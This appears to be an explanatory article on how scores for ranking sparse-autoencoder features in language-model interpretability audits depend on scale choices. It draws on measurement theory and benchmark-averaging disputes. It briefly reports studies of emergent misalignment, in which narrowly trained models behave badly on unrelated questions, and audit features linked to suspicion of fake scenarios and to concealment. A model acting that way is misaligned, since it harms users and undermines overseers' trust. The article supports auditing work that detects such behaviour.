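# Relative and absolute scales when ranking a model's internal features for audit

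## What do auditors rank inside a model, and how is each number made?

In an interpretability audit, researchers study what happens inside a language model as well as what it answers. They describe the model's internal activity in terms of features, which are directions in that activity that they interpret as concepts, such as refusal, fiction or computer code. A model has far more features than anyone can study, so auditors rank them by score and study the ones at the top of the list. Some scores are absolute, meaning that they keep the units of the model's activity. Others are relative, meaning that the auditor has divided by a maximum, taken a rank or percentile, or formed a ratio. Each of these conversions discards some information about how strong a feature is, and the choice of score can change which features rank first, even when the measurements are the same.

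Developers have begun to run such audits before releasing a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes what the company believed to be the first audit of this kind on a frontier model. The work has since spread to investigating unwanted behaviour after it occurs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing need at Anthropic to find the causes of such behaviour, which often means asking what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

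### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, updates that list layer by layer, and uses the result to predict the next token. These intermediate numbers are usually called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

Most audits concentrate on the residual stream, a list of D numbers that the model maintains for each token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. D is the dimension of the stream, which is 4,096 in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, for example. The list is a vector, so it has a direction and a length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Researchers look for directions that correspond to concepts, and measure the strength of a concept by how far the vector extends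 along its direction.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this idea to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They start from the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions, and that it fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions almost at right angles to one another. To find the directions they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. An SAE works in two steps, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, call encoding and decoding. For an activation list x, the encoder computes one number per feature:

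fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of D learned weights for feature i, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add them up", and cᵢ is a learned offset. The maximum turns every negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation list from these numbers:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Each dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i, in the same space as x, and b is a fixed starting point. Training reduces the squared distance between x and x̂, while a penalty on the size of the feature activations pushes most of them to zero. Some newer designs set activations to zero directly. For example, a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations at each token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, mainly uses a design that sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

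The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues had fewer than 300 active features on an average token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The rest belongs to no feature and gets no score, so no ranking of the features can bring it to an auditor's attention.

The dictionary's features come without labels, so researchers usually label each one by reading the texts that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues draw their displayed examples from the top 20. Researchers can also project a feature's decoder vector onto the model's vocabulary to see which output words it promotes. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, another language model wrote most of the labels, and people corrected some of them.

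Auditors can also rank a model's own neurons, the unit used in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Like an SAE feature, it therefore has an activation and an output vector, so an auditor comparing neurons faces much the same choices of scale.

### Why an audit has to rank

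The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues released have between 16,000 and one million features each. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a study of how to prevent harmful side effects of training, even the smallest SAEs have more than 60,000. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, but nearly 12 million were live.

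People can read very few of these features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for SAEs, describes 20 features as a practical size for manual analysis. An audit therefore needs an automatic way to narrow millions of features to dozens.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) shows the whole procedure. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers at OpenAI applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after the harmful training, on 44 prompts likely to elicit bad behaviour, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each candidate by adding a multiple of its decoder vector to the activations,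 and graded the answers. This left ten features. The first cut used only the activation score and removed more than 99.9% of the features, so a feature with a low score was never tested for a causal effect.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a similar method on four open models, with dictionaries of about 131,000 or 262,000 features. Only 7–27% of the features changed at all, though even 7% of 131,000 is about 9,000. For each of three training topics, the researchers took the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most of these had no evident connection to alignment and concerned conversation structure, prompt layout or single tokens. The researchers then read the descriptions and chose around 30 features per model for steering, so the final selection depended heavily on human judgement as well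 as the score.

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic published ten features for each of six datasets. On one set of test scenarios, "Fake or suspicious content" ranked first and "Colons after JSON field names in schemas" ranked sixth. The auditors picked four features related to fake or artificial content, or to AI safety, and then tested them by steering.

### From one token to an audit table

One example shows where the numbers in such lists come from. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether training has strengthened B, a hypothetical feature for fictional content. Someone has to choose a scale at five points in the process of measuring that change.

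The first choice is how to scale the SAE's inputs. Researchers commonly multiply all the activation lists by one constant so that training behaves well. Templeton and colleagues chose the constant that makes the average squared length equal to D. In a model with D = 4,096, a typical list then has length 64. McDougall and colleagues instead set the average squared length to 1, because raw lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. If B has activation 3.0 at some token under the first convention, its activation at the same token under the second would be 3.0 ÷ 64, or about 0.047. After training, McDougall and colleagues fold the constant back into the SAE, so that their released SAEs accept unscaled inputs and return activations in the model's own units. The choice of constant doesn't affect how features rank within one SAE, because it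 scales all their activations equally, but it does matter when comparing numbers from two SAEs.

The second choice is how to handle decoder length, which can change the order of a list. The decoder uses only the product of fᵢ and dᵢ, so an encoder output of 1.5 with a decoder vector of length 2 contributes as much to the reconstruction as an output of 3.0 with a vector of length 1. Templeton and colleagues therefore define a feature's activation as the encoder output times the decoder length, which for B is 3.0 either way. They use the same product in the training penalty. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its outputs and lengthening its decoder vectors, without changing the reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues get the same result by resetting every decoder vector to length 1 after each training update. If an auditor ranks raw encoder outputs from an SAE with uneven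 decoder lengths, each feature is measured in a different unit, and the order depends partly on the lengths that training happened to produce.

The activations are then averaged over tokens. If B's activations on a five-token prompt are 0, 3.0, 0, 2.0 and 0, the mean is 1.0. An activation of 1.0 on every token would give the same mean, as would 5.0 on one token and 0 on the rest, so the mean doesn't separate how often a feature is active from how strongly. The mean also depends on which tokens are included. Wang and colleagues leave out the system message, which holds the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Vetter and colleagues also leave it out, because its tokens reflect fixed context and not the model's behaviour. For one set of scenarios in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic averaged over the prompts alone. For its other misalignment tests, it included the model's responses,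 where a feature may be active simply because the model has already written that the situation looks fake.

Averages also differ in how they weight long and short prompts. Vetter and colleagues average within each prompt and then across prompts:

Zᵢ(x) = (1/|x|) Σₜ aᵢ(xₜ), and Zᵢ = the mean of Zᵢ(x) over all prompts x

In this formula, aᵢ(xₜ) is the activation of feature i at token t, and |x| is the number of tokens in the prompt. The formula weights every prompt equally, whereas pooling all the tokens first gives long prompts more weight. For example, if a feature has activation 1.0 on each token of a 10-token prompt and zero throughout a 90-token prompt, the formula gives 0.5 and pooling gives 0.1.

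In the fourth step, auditors subtract a feature's mean activation in one checkpoint from its mean in a later one. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. If B's activations on the same five tokens are 0, 4.0, 0, 3.5 and 0 in the later checkpoint, the mean is now 1.50, a change of +0.50. This is a simple form of model diffing, which an article on Anthropic's interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, defines as analysing internal representations to understand how two language models differ.

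A difference depends on what the auditor subtracts. Wang and colleagues subtract the model as it stood before the harmful training. Vetter and colleagues subtract a sister model that they trained on good answers in the same field:

Δᵢ = Zᵢ(misaligned) − Zᵢ(aligned)

This reference should cancel out changes that come only from training on medicine or law. The two procedures can give the same feature different scores even when their measurements of the misaligned model agree.

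Subtraction also assumes that one SAE describes both checkpoints about equally well. Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot from Sonnet 4.5's post-training phase and checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. This is a sensible check on the dictionary as a whole, but it doesn't show whether each feature fits both checkpoints equally well.

So far B has a raw score, measured in the units of the model's activations. The auditor's last choice is whether to keep that score or convert it. An auditor may divide an activation by a maximum, usually the largest value the feature reached on some corpus, to get a max-normalized score, or may report only the feature's position or percentile in the sorted list, which is a rank score. Wang and colleagues call their "toxic persona" feature #10 because it ranked tenth by average increase over nine misaligned models.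 Anthropic's ten-feature lists for Sonnet 4.5 give positions and labels without sizes, though a separate chart shows average activations for the four features of interest. Units are sometimes omitted for reasons unrelated to measurement, as when Templeton and colleagues left them off certain plots because Claude 3 Sonnet is a proprietary model.

Steering tests use their own scales for strength. Wang and colleagues plot steering strength relative to the typical length of an activation vector in the chosen layer, and Anthropic likewise set the length of its SAE steering vectors relative to the average length of the residual stream. Vetter and colleagues had to use different strength ranges for different model families because decoder lengths vary between models. In their plot of each model's best feature, they divide the strength by the largest value they tried on that model. A strength of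 0.5 on that plot means half of the maximum tested on that model, so equal values don't show that two models were steered equally strongly.

### The scores in use

Change in mean activation is the usual first filter in studies of emergent misalignment, but auditors have several other scores to choose from.

| Score | How an auditor computes it | What a high value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Average over the tokens of a set of texts | The feature is active often, strongly or both |
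| Maximum activation | Largest value at any single token of a corpus | The feature has a high peak, however rare |
| Change between checkpoints | Mean in the later checkpoint minus mean in the earlier one | Activation rose during training |
| Decoder norm | Length of the feature's decoder vector | One unit of encoder output adds a long vector |
| Cosine with a direction | Dot product of the decoder vector and a chosen direction, divided by both lengths | The two point nearly the same way |
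| Attribution | Activation times the rate at which some output changes with that activation | The output depends strongly on the feature, to a first approximation |

An auditor can also compare a feature's mean activation on two sets of text instead of in two checkpoints. To find features for a concept such as positive sentiment, Karvonen and colleagues compare each feature's mean activation on examples that have the concept with its mean on examples that lack it. Maximum activation is also the usual divisor in a max-normalized score, and that divisor can change when an auditor changes the corpus.

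Decoder norm is useful in a crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once. Each crosscoder feature has one shared activation and a separate decoder vector for each model. The lengths of the two vectors show how much of the feature each model's reconstruction uses. Decoder norm gives an auditor no information if the SAE fixes all its decoder vectors at length 1.

Cosine doesn't measure strength. It runs from −1 to 1, and doubling either vector leaves it unchanged. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the auditors compared a feature for "unsafe and risky code" with directions they had found for emotions. The ten closest all belonged to negative, agitated emotions, and the top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", at a cosine of 0.13. A reader needs to know the number of dimensions to judge whether 0.13 is weak. In 4,096 dimensions, for example, two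 random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value.

Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the model's output. The auditor picks an output quantity, such as the score the model gives to one possible next word, and works out how fast it would change if the feature's activation changed slightly. Multiplying that rate by the activation gives the estimate. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used gradient attribution to find causally important features. Halving the encoder output and doubling the decoder vector leaves the estimate unchanged, because the rate doubles as the activation halves. The estimate is in the units of the chosen output, so it avoids the second scale choice above. But it depends on which output the auditor picked, and it assumes that the output would keep changing at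 the same rate as the activation fell to zero.

### Four invented features

Feature B is one of four features in this example. The numbers are invented and describe one SAE applied to an early and a late checkpoint of the same model, with the same prompts for both. Every decoder vector has length 1, so all the activations share a unit. The corpus maximum is a feature's largest activation at any token in a large body of text.

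| Feature | Concept | Mean activation, early | Mean activation, late | Corpus maximum | Raw change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Formatting | 8.00 | 8.80 | 40 | +0.80 |
| B | Fictional content | 1.00 | 1.50 | 10 | +0.50 |
| C | Concealment | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.04 |
| D | Refusal | 4.00 | 4.40 | 20 | +0.40 |

The raw change is the late mean minus the early mean. A ranks first at +0.80, followed by B and D, and C ranks last with a change one-twentieth the size of A's. An auditor with time to read only one feature would therefore read A, which is about formatting. The real lists also mix punctuation and document layout with features of obvious concern. Other scores rank C or B first.

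## What kind of scale is a feature score on?

Feature A ranks above B in the invented table because its change of +0.80 is larger than B's +0.50. This comparison is sound only if both numbers have the same unit, which an SAE doesn't guarantee. Measurement theory offers a way to check. It separates statements about the things measured from statements whose truth depends on a convention, such as the choice between metres and feet.

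### Stevens's four types

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (Vieland, 2018) explains that the types can be told apart either by what people can do with the numbers or by how people can transform the numbers without changing what they mean. Such a transformation is called admissible.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Comparisons it supports | Example |
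|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Order | Grades of air quality |
| Interval | x → rx + s, with r > 0 | Order and differences | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | x → rx, with r > 0 | Order, differences and ratios | Length, mass |

The more transformations a scale allows, the less information its numbers carry. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, gives the example of cities that grade their air from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent). They could use 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 instead, so a grade of 4 doesn't mean the air is twice as good as at grade 2.

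A statement is meaningful if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) stress in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that this is a technical sense of the word. For example, the claim that a Chihuahua is three times as tall as a Great Dane is meaningful because it is false in both metres and feet.

Their example with temperatures shows how a statement can fail the test. Five readings in Paris are 2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 °C, and five in Rome are 1, 2, 4, 15 and 34 °C. Rome has the higher mean in both Celsius (11.2 against 10.4) and Fahrenheit (52.16 against 50.72). The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five readings, is higher for Paris in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) but higher for Rome in Fahrenheit (48.17 against 46.74). Which city has the higher geometric mean therefore depends on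 where the temperature scale has its zero.

In 1951 Stevens extended the idea from single comparisons to statistics. Velleman and Wilkinson summarize his rules in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993). Ordinal data permit medians and percentiles, interval data also permit means and standard deviations, and ratio data also permit geometric means. Textbooks soon adopted the rules, but many statisticians rejected them.

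### How a scale earns its type

Stevens's table doesn't explain how to find out which type a set of numbers belongs to. The representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement* (from 1971), derives the type from a structure in the things measured. The standard example is a collection of rods. People can lay two rods side by side to see which is longer, and they can join two rods end to end, all without using numbers. A scale φ assigns each rod a number that matches both operations:

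- rod a is longer than rod b exactly when φ(a) > φ(b);
- φ(a joined to b) = φ(a) + φ(b).

A representation theorem gives the conditions rods must meet for such an assignment of numbers to exist. A uniqueness theorem gives how much choice remains. For rods, the mathematician Otto Hölder proved that any two valid assignments differ only by a positive constant factor. Length is therefore on a ratio scale because of how rods behave when joined, and calling other numbers "ratio data" doesn't put them on a ratio scale.

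A feature's activation can pass this test if the auditor is careful about what it measures. At each token, feature i adds the vector fᵢdᵢ to the SAE's reconstruction. An auditor can compare two such contributions by length and can lay contributions along the same direction end to end, so 1.0 of B plus 2.0 of B makes 3.0 of B. The length of a contribution is therefore on a ratio scale for the same reason that the length of a rod is, and zero means that the feature contributes nothing.

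Lengths add up in this way only when the contributions point in the same direction. If A contributes 3.0 and B contributes 4.0 at a right angle to it, together they move the reconstruction by 5.0, not 7.0. An auditor can still say that B's contribution is longer than A's, but can't add up several features' activations to get the length of their combined contribution.

The argument also covers only length. It doesn't imply that an activation of 4.0 on B, labeled "fictional content", stands for twice as much fiction as 2.0. No operation comparable to joining rods combines two amounts of fiction into a larger amount. Reading activations as proportional to the amount of fiction is a further claim that needs separate evidence.

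### The free unit in a sparse autoencoder

Because the reconstruction depends only on the product of encoder output and decoder vector, each feature's unit is open to choice. To see this, take any positive number r and multiply feature i's encoder weights and offset by it. Since max(0, rz) = r · max(0, z), the encoder output becomes r times as large. Then divide the decoder vector by r:

(r fᵢ(x)) · (dᵢ / r) = fᵢ(x) dᵢ

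The feature's contribution is unchanged at every token. In SAEs that set activations below a learned threshold to zero, the threshold must also be multiplied by r. Each feature can have its own r, so a dictionary of 34 million features has 34 million units that the reconstruction error cannot determine. The sparsity penalty that Templeton and colleagues use doesn't determine them either, because it applies to the same product.

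TopK SAEs are a partial exception, because rescaling one feature's encoder could change which features they keep at a token. After that selection, an auditor can still rescale the remaining activations and their decoder vectors as freely as in any other design.

This freedom can reorder an audit list. Suppose the SAE in the invented example had decoder vectors of uneven length but still made the same reconstructions.

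| Feature | Decoder length | Mean encoder output, early | Mean encoder output, late | Change in encoder output | Change in length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (formatting) | 2 | 4.00 | 4.40 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| B (fictional content) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| C (concealment) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.00 | +0.80 | +0.04 |
| D (refusal) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.10 | +0.10 | +0.40 |

An auditor who ranks by encoder output now reads C first, and A drops to third. The new order comes entirely from the decoder lengths, since the model and every reconstruction are the same as before.

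Setting every decoder length to 1, or multiplying each output by its decoder length, removes the problem by giving all the dictionary's features the same unit, length in activation space. The only remaining free constant applies to the whole dictionary and corresponds to the scaling of the SAE's inputs. Vieland notes that Lord Kelvin originally called a temperature scale absolute if its degree meant the same for every substance, whether or not the scale had a zero. A common unit is absolute in this sense because an activation of 1.0 means the same length for every feature. It does not establish that the model responds equally to equal lengths in different directions.

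Dividing each feature's activation by its own constant, such as its corpus maximum, gives every feature a separate unit again. This preserves ratios within a feature, so C's late mean is five times its early mean in both the table above and the original one, but strengths can no longer be compared between features. *Heterofusion* (Smilde, Song and colleagues, 2019), a paper on combining different kinds of biological data, describes a similar difficulty in biology, where most measurements of proteins and small molecules are relative intensities and become ratio-scaled concentrations only when a laboratory has made calibration lines. Decoder length works like a calibration line because it converts each feature's activation into a quantity that all the features share.

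Taking logarithms produces what Vieland calls a "rubber scale", whose unit changes size along its range. On a logarithmic version of the Fahrenheit scale, for example, the step from 99 to 100 degrees is about 0.01 and the step from 49 to 50 is about 0.02. Similarly, A's rise from 8.00 to 8.80 becomes 0.10 in natural logarithms, while C's rise from 0.01 to 0.05 becomes 1.61. Ranking by change in logarithm is equivalent to ranking by ratio, so C comes first. Decoder lengths don't affect this ranking, because a constant factor cancels out of a ratio.

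Some audit scores, such as a cosine or the share of tokens at which a feature is active, have no free unit, so multiplying them by a constant would make them wrong. Velleman and Wilkinson use percentages as an example of ordinary data that fit none of Stevens's four scale types. Auditors can compare such scores between features without fixing decoder lengths, but they don't measure the length of a contribution.

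### Which audit statements survive

Three groups of transformations matter in practice. If all decoder vectors have length 1, the scores can be rescaled only by one constant shared by all features. If the decoder lengths are unknown, or if someone has divided each feature by an undisclosed number, each feature's scores can be rescaled by a separate constant. If only the order of the scores is available, they can be transformed by any increasing function, provided that the same function applies to every score. The table shows which statements keep their truth value when each group is applied to the mean activations, assuming that a feature's constant is the same in both checkpoints.

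| Statement | One constant for all features | A separate constant for each feature | Any increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is stronger than B" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "A is twice as strong as B" | Yes | No | No |
| "A rose" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A doubled" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A grew more than B" | Yes | No | No |
| "A grew by a larger factor than B" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A is in the top ten by mean activation" | Yes | No | Yes |
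| "A is in the top ten by change in mean activation" | Yes | No | No |
| "A's mean activation is 8.80" | No | No | No |

In the invented example, B grew more than D, by 0.50 against 0.40. Squaring every mean keeps the features in the same order within each checkpoint, but B then grows by 1.25 and D by 3.36. An auditor who knows only how the features rank in each checkpoint therefore can't tell whether B or D grew more. Even the statement "A doubled" fails if the scaling constant differs between checkpoints, for example because someone divided each checkpoint's activations by that checkpoint's maximum.

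Taking a mean over tokens also requires more than the order of the activations. B's early activations on the five-token prompt (0, 3.0, 0, 2.0 and 0) have the same mean as those of a feature with activation 1.0 at every token. Squaring the activations before averaging keeps their order but raises B's mean to 2.6, while the other feature's stays at 1.0. A ranking by change in mean activation therefore relies on differences between activations being meaningful. They are meaningful when decoder lengths are fixed, because they are then differences in length.

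### Averages when the units are independent

Auditors often want one number for a group of features, such as those related to deception. If the features have separate units, the choice of average can decide the result. Computer engineers met this problem in the 1980s when summarizing a machine's speed on several test programs. They commonly divided each program's running time by its time on a reference machine and averaged the ratios. Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued in *How not to lie with statistics* that the arithmetic mean of these ratios leads to mistaken conclusions, and recommended the geometric mean.

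The running times below, in an unspecified unit, come from their paper. The weights are 0.6 for program 1 and 0.4 for program 2. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Machine | Program 1 | Program 2 | Mean of raw times | Mean relative to X | Mean relative to Y | Mean relative to Z | Geometric mean of raw times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 23.0 |
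| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 30.3 |

Each machine comes out fastest when it serves as the reference. Geometric means avoid this because a change of reference multiplies every machine's geometric mean by the same factor, which leaves the order alone. The mathematics allows few alternatives. Marichal reports a theorem by Aczél and colleagues on combining positive ratio-scaled quantities whose units are chosen independently. If the result is also to be on a ratio scale, the formula must be a product of the form

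a · g₁(x₁) · g₂(x₂) · … · gₙ(xₙ), where gᵢ(xy) = gᵢ(x) gᵢ(y)

For continuous formulas, this means multiplying powers of the inputs, which excludes sums and therefore arithmetic means. If the inputs share a common unit, far more formulas are available, including the arithmetic mean and the maximum.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". In the example, it ranks Y as the fastest machine, although Y takes the longest to finish the weighted workload. Because running times are all in seconds, Smith recommends adding them before dividing by a reference. Fleming and Wallace had already accepted arithmetic means for raw times.

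The same choice arises in an audit. Suppose one feature doubles between two checkpoints and another halves. Relative to the early checkpoint, the mean of the two ratios is (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, so the group seems to have grown by a quarter. Relative to the late checkpoint, the early one also scores 1.25, so the group seems to have shrunk. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. But if the first feature went from 8.0 to 16.0 and the second from 0.02 to 0.01, reporting no change would hide almost all of the change in activation. If the scores share a unit, the auditor can follow Smith and average the raw scores before taking a ratio. The geometric mean also falls to zero if even one feature has a mean activation of zero.

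A common unit doesn't determine which average to use, however. In another of Smith's examples, one computer takes 1 second and 1,000 seconds on two programs of equal size, and a second computer takes 20 seconds on each. The mean speed, in millions of operations per second, is 50.1 for the first and 5.0 for the second, even though the first needs 25 times as long to finish both programs. The mean speed is misleading because the buyer cares about total time. An auditor likewise has to decide which total matters before averaging, because the scale type doesn't determine this.

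Even fewer summaries are valid for ranks. Marichal shows that if a summary treats all its inputs alike, never falls when an input rises, and commutes with every increasing transformation, it must pick out one position in the sorted inputs, such as the minimum or the maximum. The mean of several ranks doesn't meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging each feature's increases across models before ranking the features.

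### Objections to rules based on scale type

Many statisticians think Stevens's rules do more harm than good. The best-known attack on them is a story Frederic Lord published in 1953. A professor who sells football shirt numbers is accused of selling unusually low ones to first-year students. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels and can't be averaged. A statistician averages them anyway to test whether they are too low, arguing that the calculation doesn't depend on where the numbers came from.

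Ferrante and colleagues cite a reply by Scholten and Borsboom, who argue that the statistician uses the mean to test whether someone has tampered with the machine that hands out the numbers. For that question, the numbers do have the structure of an interval scale. On this analysis, Lord's calculation is correct and compatible with Stevens, but it doesn't justify averaging labels as if they measured something about the players.

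Velleman and Wilkinson collect broader complaints from other critics. Louis Guttman argued that analysts should decide how to treat data by choosing a loss function, which specifies exactly which errors count and how much, rather than by asking which calculations are permitted. John Tukey pointed out that all knowledge is approximate, and that under a strict rule a nearly perfect interval scale counts only as an ordering. Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich ran simulations in which the difference between ordinal and interval data hardly mattered for typical data. John Gaito sarcastically attacked the measurement theorists in 1980, and Townsend and Ashby replied in 1984, though a later observer thought the two sides often missed each other's point. Stevens himself had conceded in 1951 that means of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson mainly argue that banning statistics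 by scale type doesn't work in practice.

More recently, Larroulet Philippi argued in *On Measurement Scales* that the distinction between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse. Researchers may have good reason to believe that the steps of a scale are roughly equal without knowing that they are exactly equal, and the usual rules don't account for this partial knowledge.

These objections are strong arguments against a ban on averaging activations. Wang and colleagues used changes in mean activation to find features that altered the model's behaviour when used for steering, even though nobody has shown that activation is proportional to the strength of a concept. They might not have tried this if they had followed Stevens strictly.

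The objections are much weaker against the need for a common unit. Tukey's defence of approximation and the simulations by Baker and colleagues concern scales whose steps are somewhat uneven, whereas free decoder lengths can differ by any factor, and do so by a factor of 80 in the invented example. Guttman's own test leads to the same conclusion. The loss function that Templeton and colleagues minimize has the same value for every choice of units, so it gives no reason to prefer one ranking of encoder outputs to another, though it does determine the product of output and decoder length.

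### The dispute over search metrics

The argument resumed recently among researchers who evaluate search engines. They score each page of results and average the scores over many queries. One common metric, reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first relevant document is at the top of the page, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The drop from first to second place is three times the drop from second to third.

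*A General Theory of IR Evaluation Measures* (Ferrante, Ferro and Pontarollo, 2018) examines which information retrieval metrics are interval scales. It finds that precision and recall, which score an unordered set of results, always are. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr later proposed a correction for metrics that are not interval scales. The correction lists all possible result pages, sorts them by the metric, and replaces each score with its position in the sorted list. The new scores are equally spaced and preserve the old order.

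Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, replied that unequal spacing isn't a fault if there is an external reason for each value. Moffat's example is a university with four ranks of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. If one professor is in the lowest rank, four are in the next, three in the third and two in the highest, the university pays $8,250 a week, or $825 on average. The provost can use that average even though the ranks are ordinal and the salaries are unevenly spaced. Replacing the salaries with evenly spaced values would distort it. Moffat argues that reciprocal rank is just as legitimate if it reflects how useful a page is to some identified group of users.

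Ferrante and colleagues answered that Moffat uses "meaningful" in its everyday sense, and that a good reason for choosing a number doesn't give that number the properties of a scale. They hold that an interval scale requires equally spaced steps in the things measured. They concluded that the salaries are not an interval scale and that their mean is not meaningful.

The conclusion about salaries goes too far, because payments add up. $8,250 is an amount of money that leaves the university's account, and half of any payment is also a possible payment. The average is therefore meaningful as an amount of money, though Ferrante and colleagues are right that it doesn't measure seniority. For reciprocal rank, the conclusion depends on whether users find a first-place answer twice as useful as a second-place one. Moffat accepts that showing this takes argument or observation, but the metric's formula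 provides neither.

Feature activations, treated as lengths, behave like dollars. They add along a direction, can be divided into equal parts, and have a meaningful average once the decoder lengths are fixed. Treated as amounts of concealment or fiction, they are more like seniority or usefulness, so an auditor needs evidence from outside the SAE before reading C's fivefold rise as five times as much concealment. The correction proposed for search metrics would work poorly for features because it turns scores into positions, and equal steps in position would then represent very unequal steps in length.

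### Declaring the scale

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying this kind of analysis to AI as a whole. It argues that AI evaluation produces results that researchers often can't compare, and sorts some familiar measures by Stevens's types. A model's architecture is nominal, its leaderboard position is ordinal, and its training time, energy use and parameter count are on ratio scales. A capability score from a statistical model of test answers could be on an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero.

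The most useful part for auditors is a rule that every measurement should come with four declarations: the objects measured, the number system, the mapping from objects to numbers, and the transformations that preserve the information. For activations in an SAE with unit-length decoder vectors, the objects would be the features' contributions at each token, which an auditor compares by length. The numbers would be the non-negative reals, and the mapping would assign each contribution its activation. The other common scores differ mainly in what they measure and which transformations preserve their information.

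| Score | What it measures | What leaves the information intact |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, decoder length 1 | Length of a feature's contribution | One positive constant for all features |
| Encoder output, decoder length unknown | The same length, in a unit peculiar to the feature | A separate positive constant for each feature |
| Max-normalized score | Activation as a share of the feature's own maximum on a named corpus | Nothing, because the divisor fixes the unit |
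| Rank score, read as a sign of strength | Order of strength within a named list | Any increasing function |

A max-normalized score is a valid measure of how close a feature comes to its own maximum, but not of how strong the feature is compared with others.

Perrier's paper outlines a research programme and reports no experiments. Its examples from inside a model are weights and gradient magnitudes, so the table above applies its rule to a case it doesn't discuss. The paper also borrows a distinction from metrology, the science of measurement, between an instrument's indication and the outcome that someone infers from it using a model of how the instrument works. C's activation is an indication, and the amount of concealment in the model's processing would be an outcome. To infer that outcome from C's activation, an auditor would need a tested account of how the two are related.

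## What disappears when a score is divided by a maximum?

Dividing an activation by a maximum turns it into a share between 0 and 1, which is convenient for plots, colours and cut-offs. This always removes the activation's units. What else it removes depends on which maximum the auditor uses, and researchers use the word "normalized" for at least three different calculations.

### Possible divisors

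Dividing each feature's score by that feature's own corpus maximum gives every feature a separate unit. If the maximum is 40 for feature A and 10 for feature B, a result of 0.3 means an original score of 12 for A and 3.0 for B.

Another option is to divide a whole list of scores by its largest entry. A has the largest raw change in the example, +0.80, so A scores 1.00, B 0.63, D 0.50 and C 0.05. Dividing every score by the same number preserves their order and ratios but removes their overall magnitude. If every change were a thousand times smaller, the scaled scores would be the same. They also depend on which features are in the list, since adding one with a change of +4.00 would cut all four scores to a fifth of their current values.

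Scaling two lists separately loses more information. Suppose the auditor divides the early means by 8.00, the largest early mean, and the late means by 8.80, the largest late mean. A then scores 1.00 in both checkpoints and D scores 0.50 in both, so the scores no longer show that each grew by 10%. B rises from 0.13 to 0.17 and ranks first for growth.

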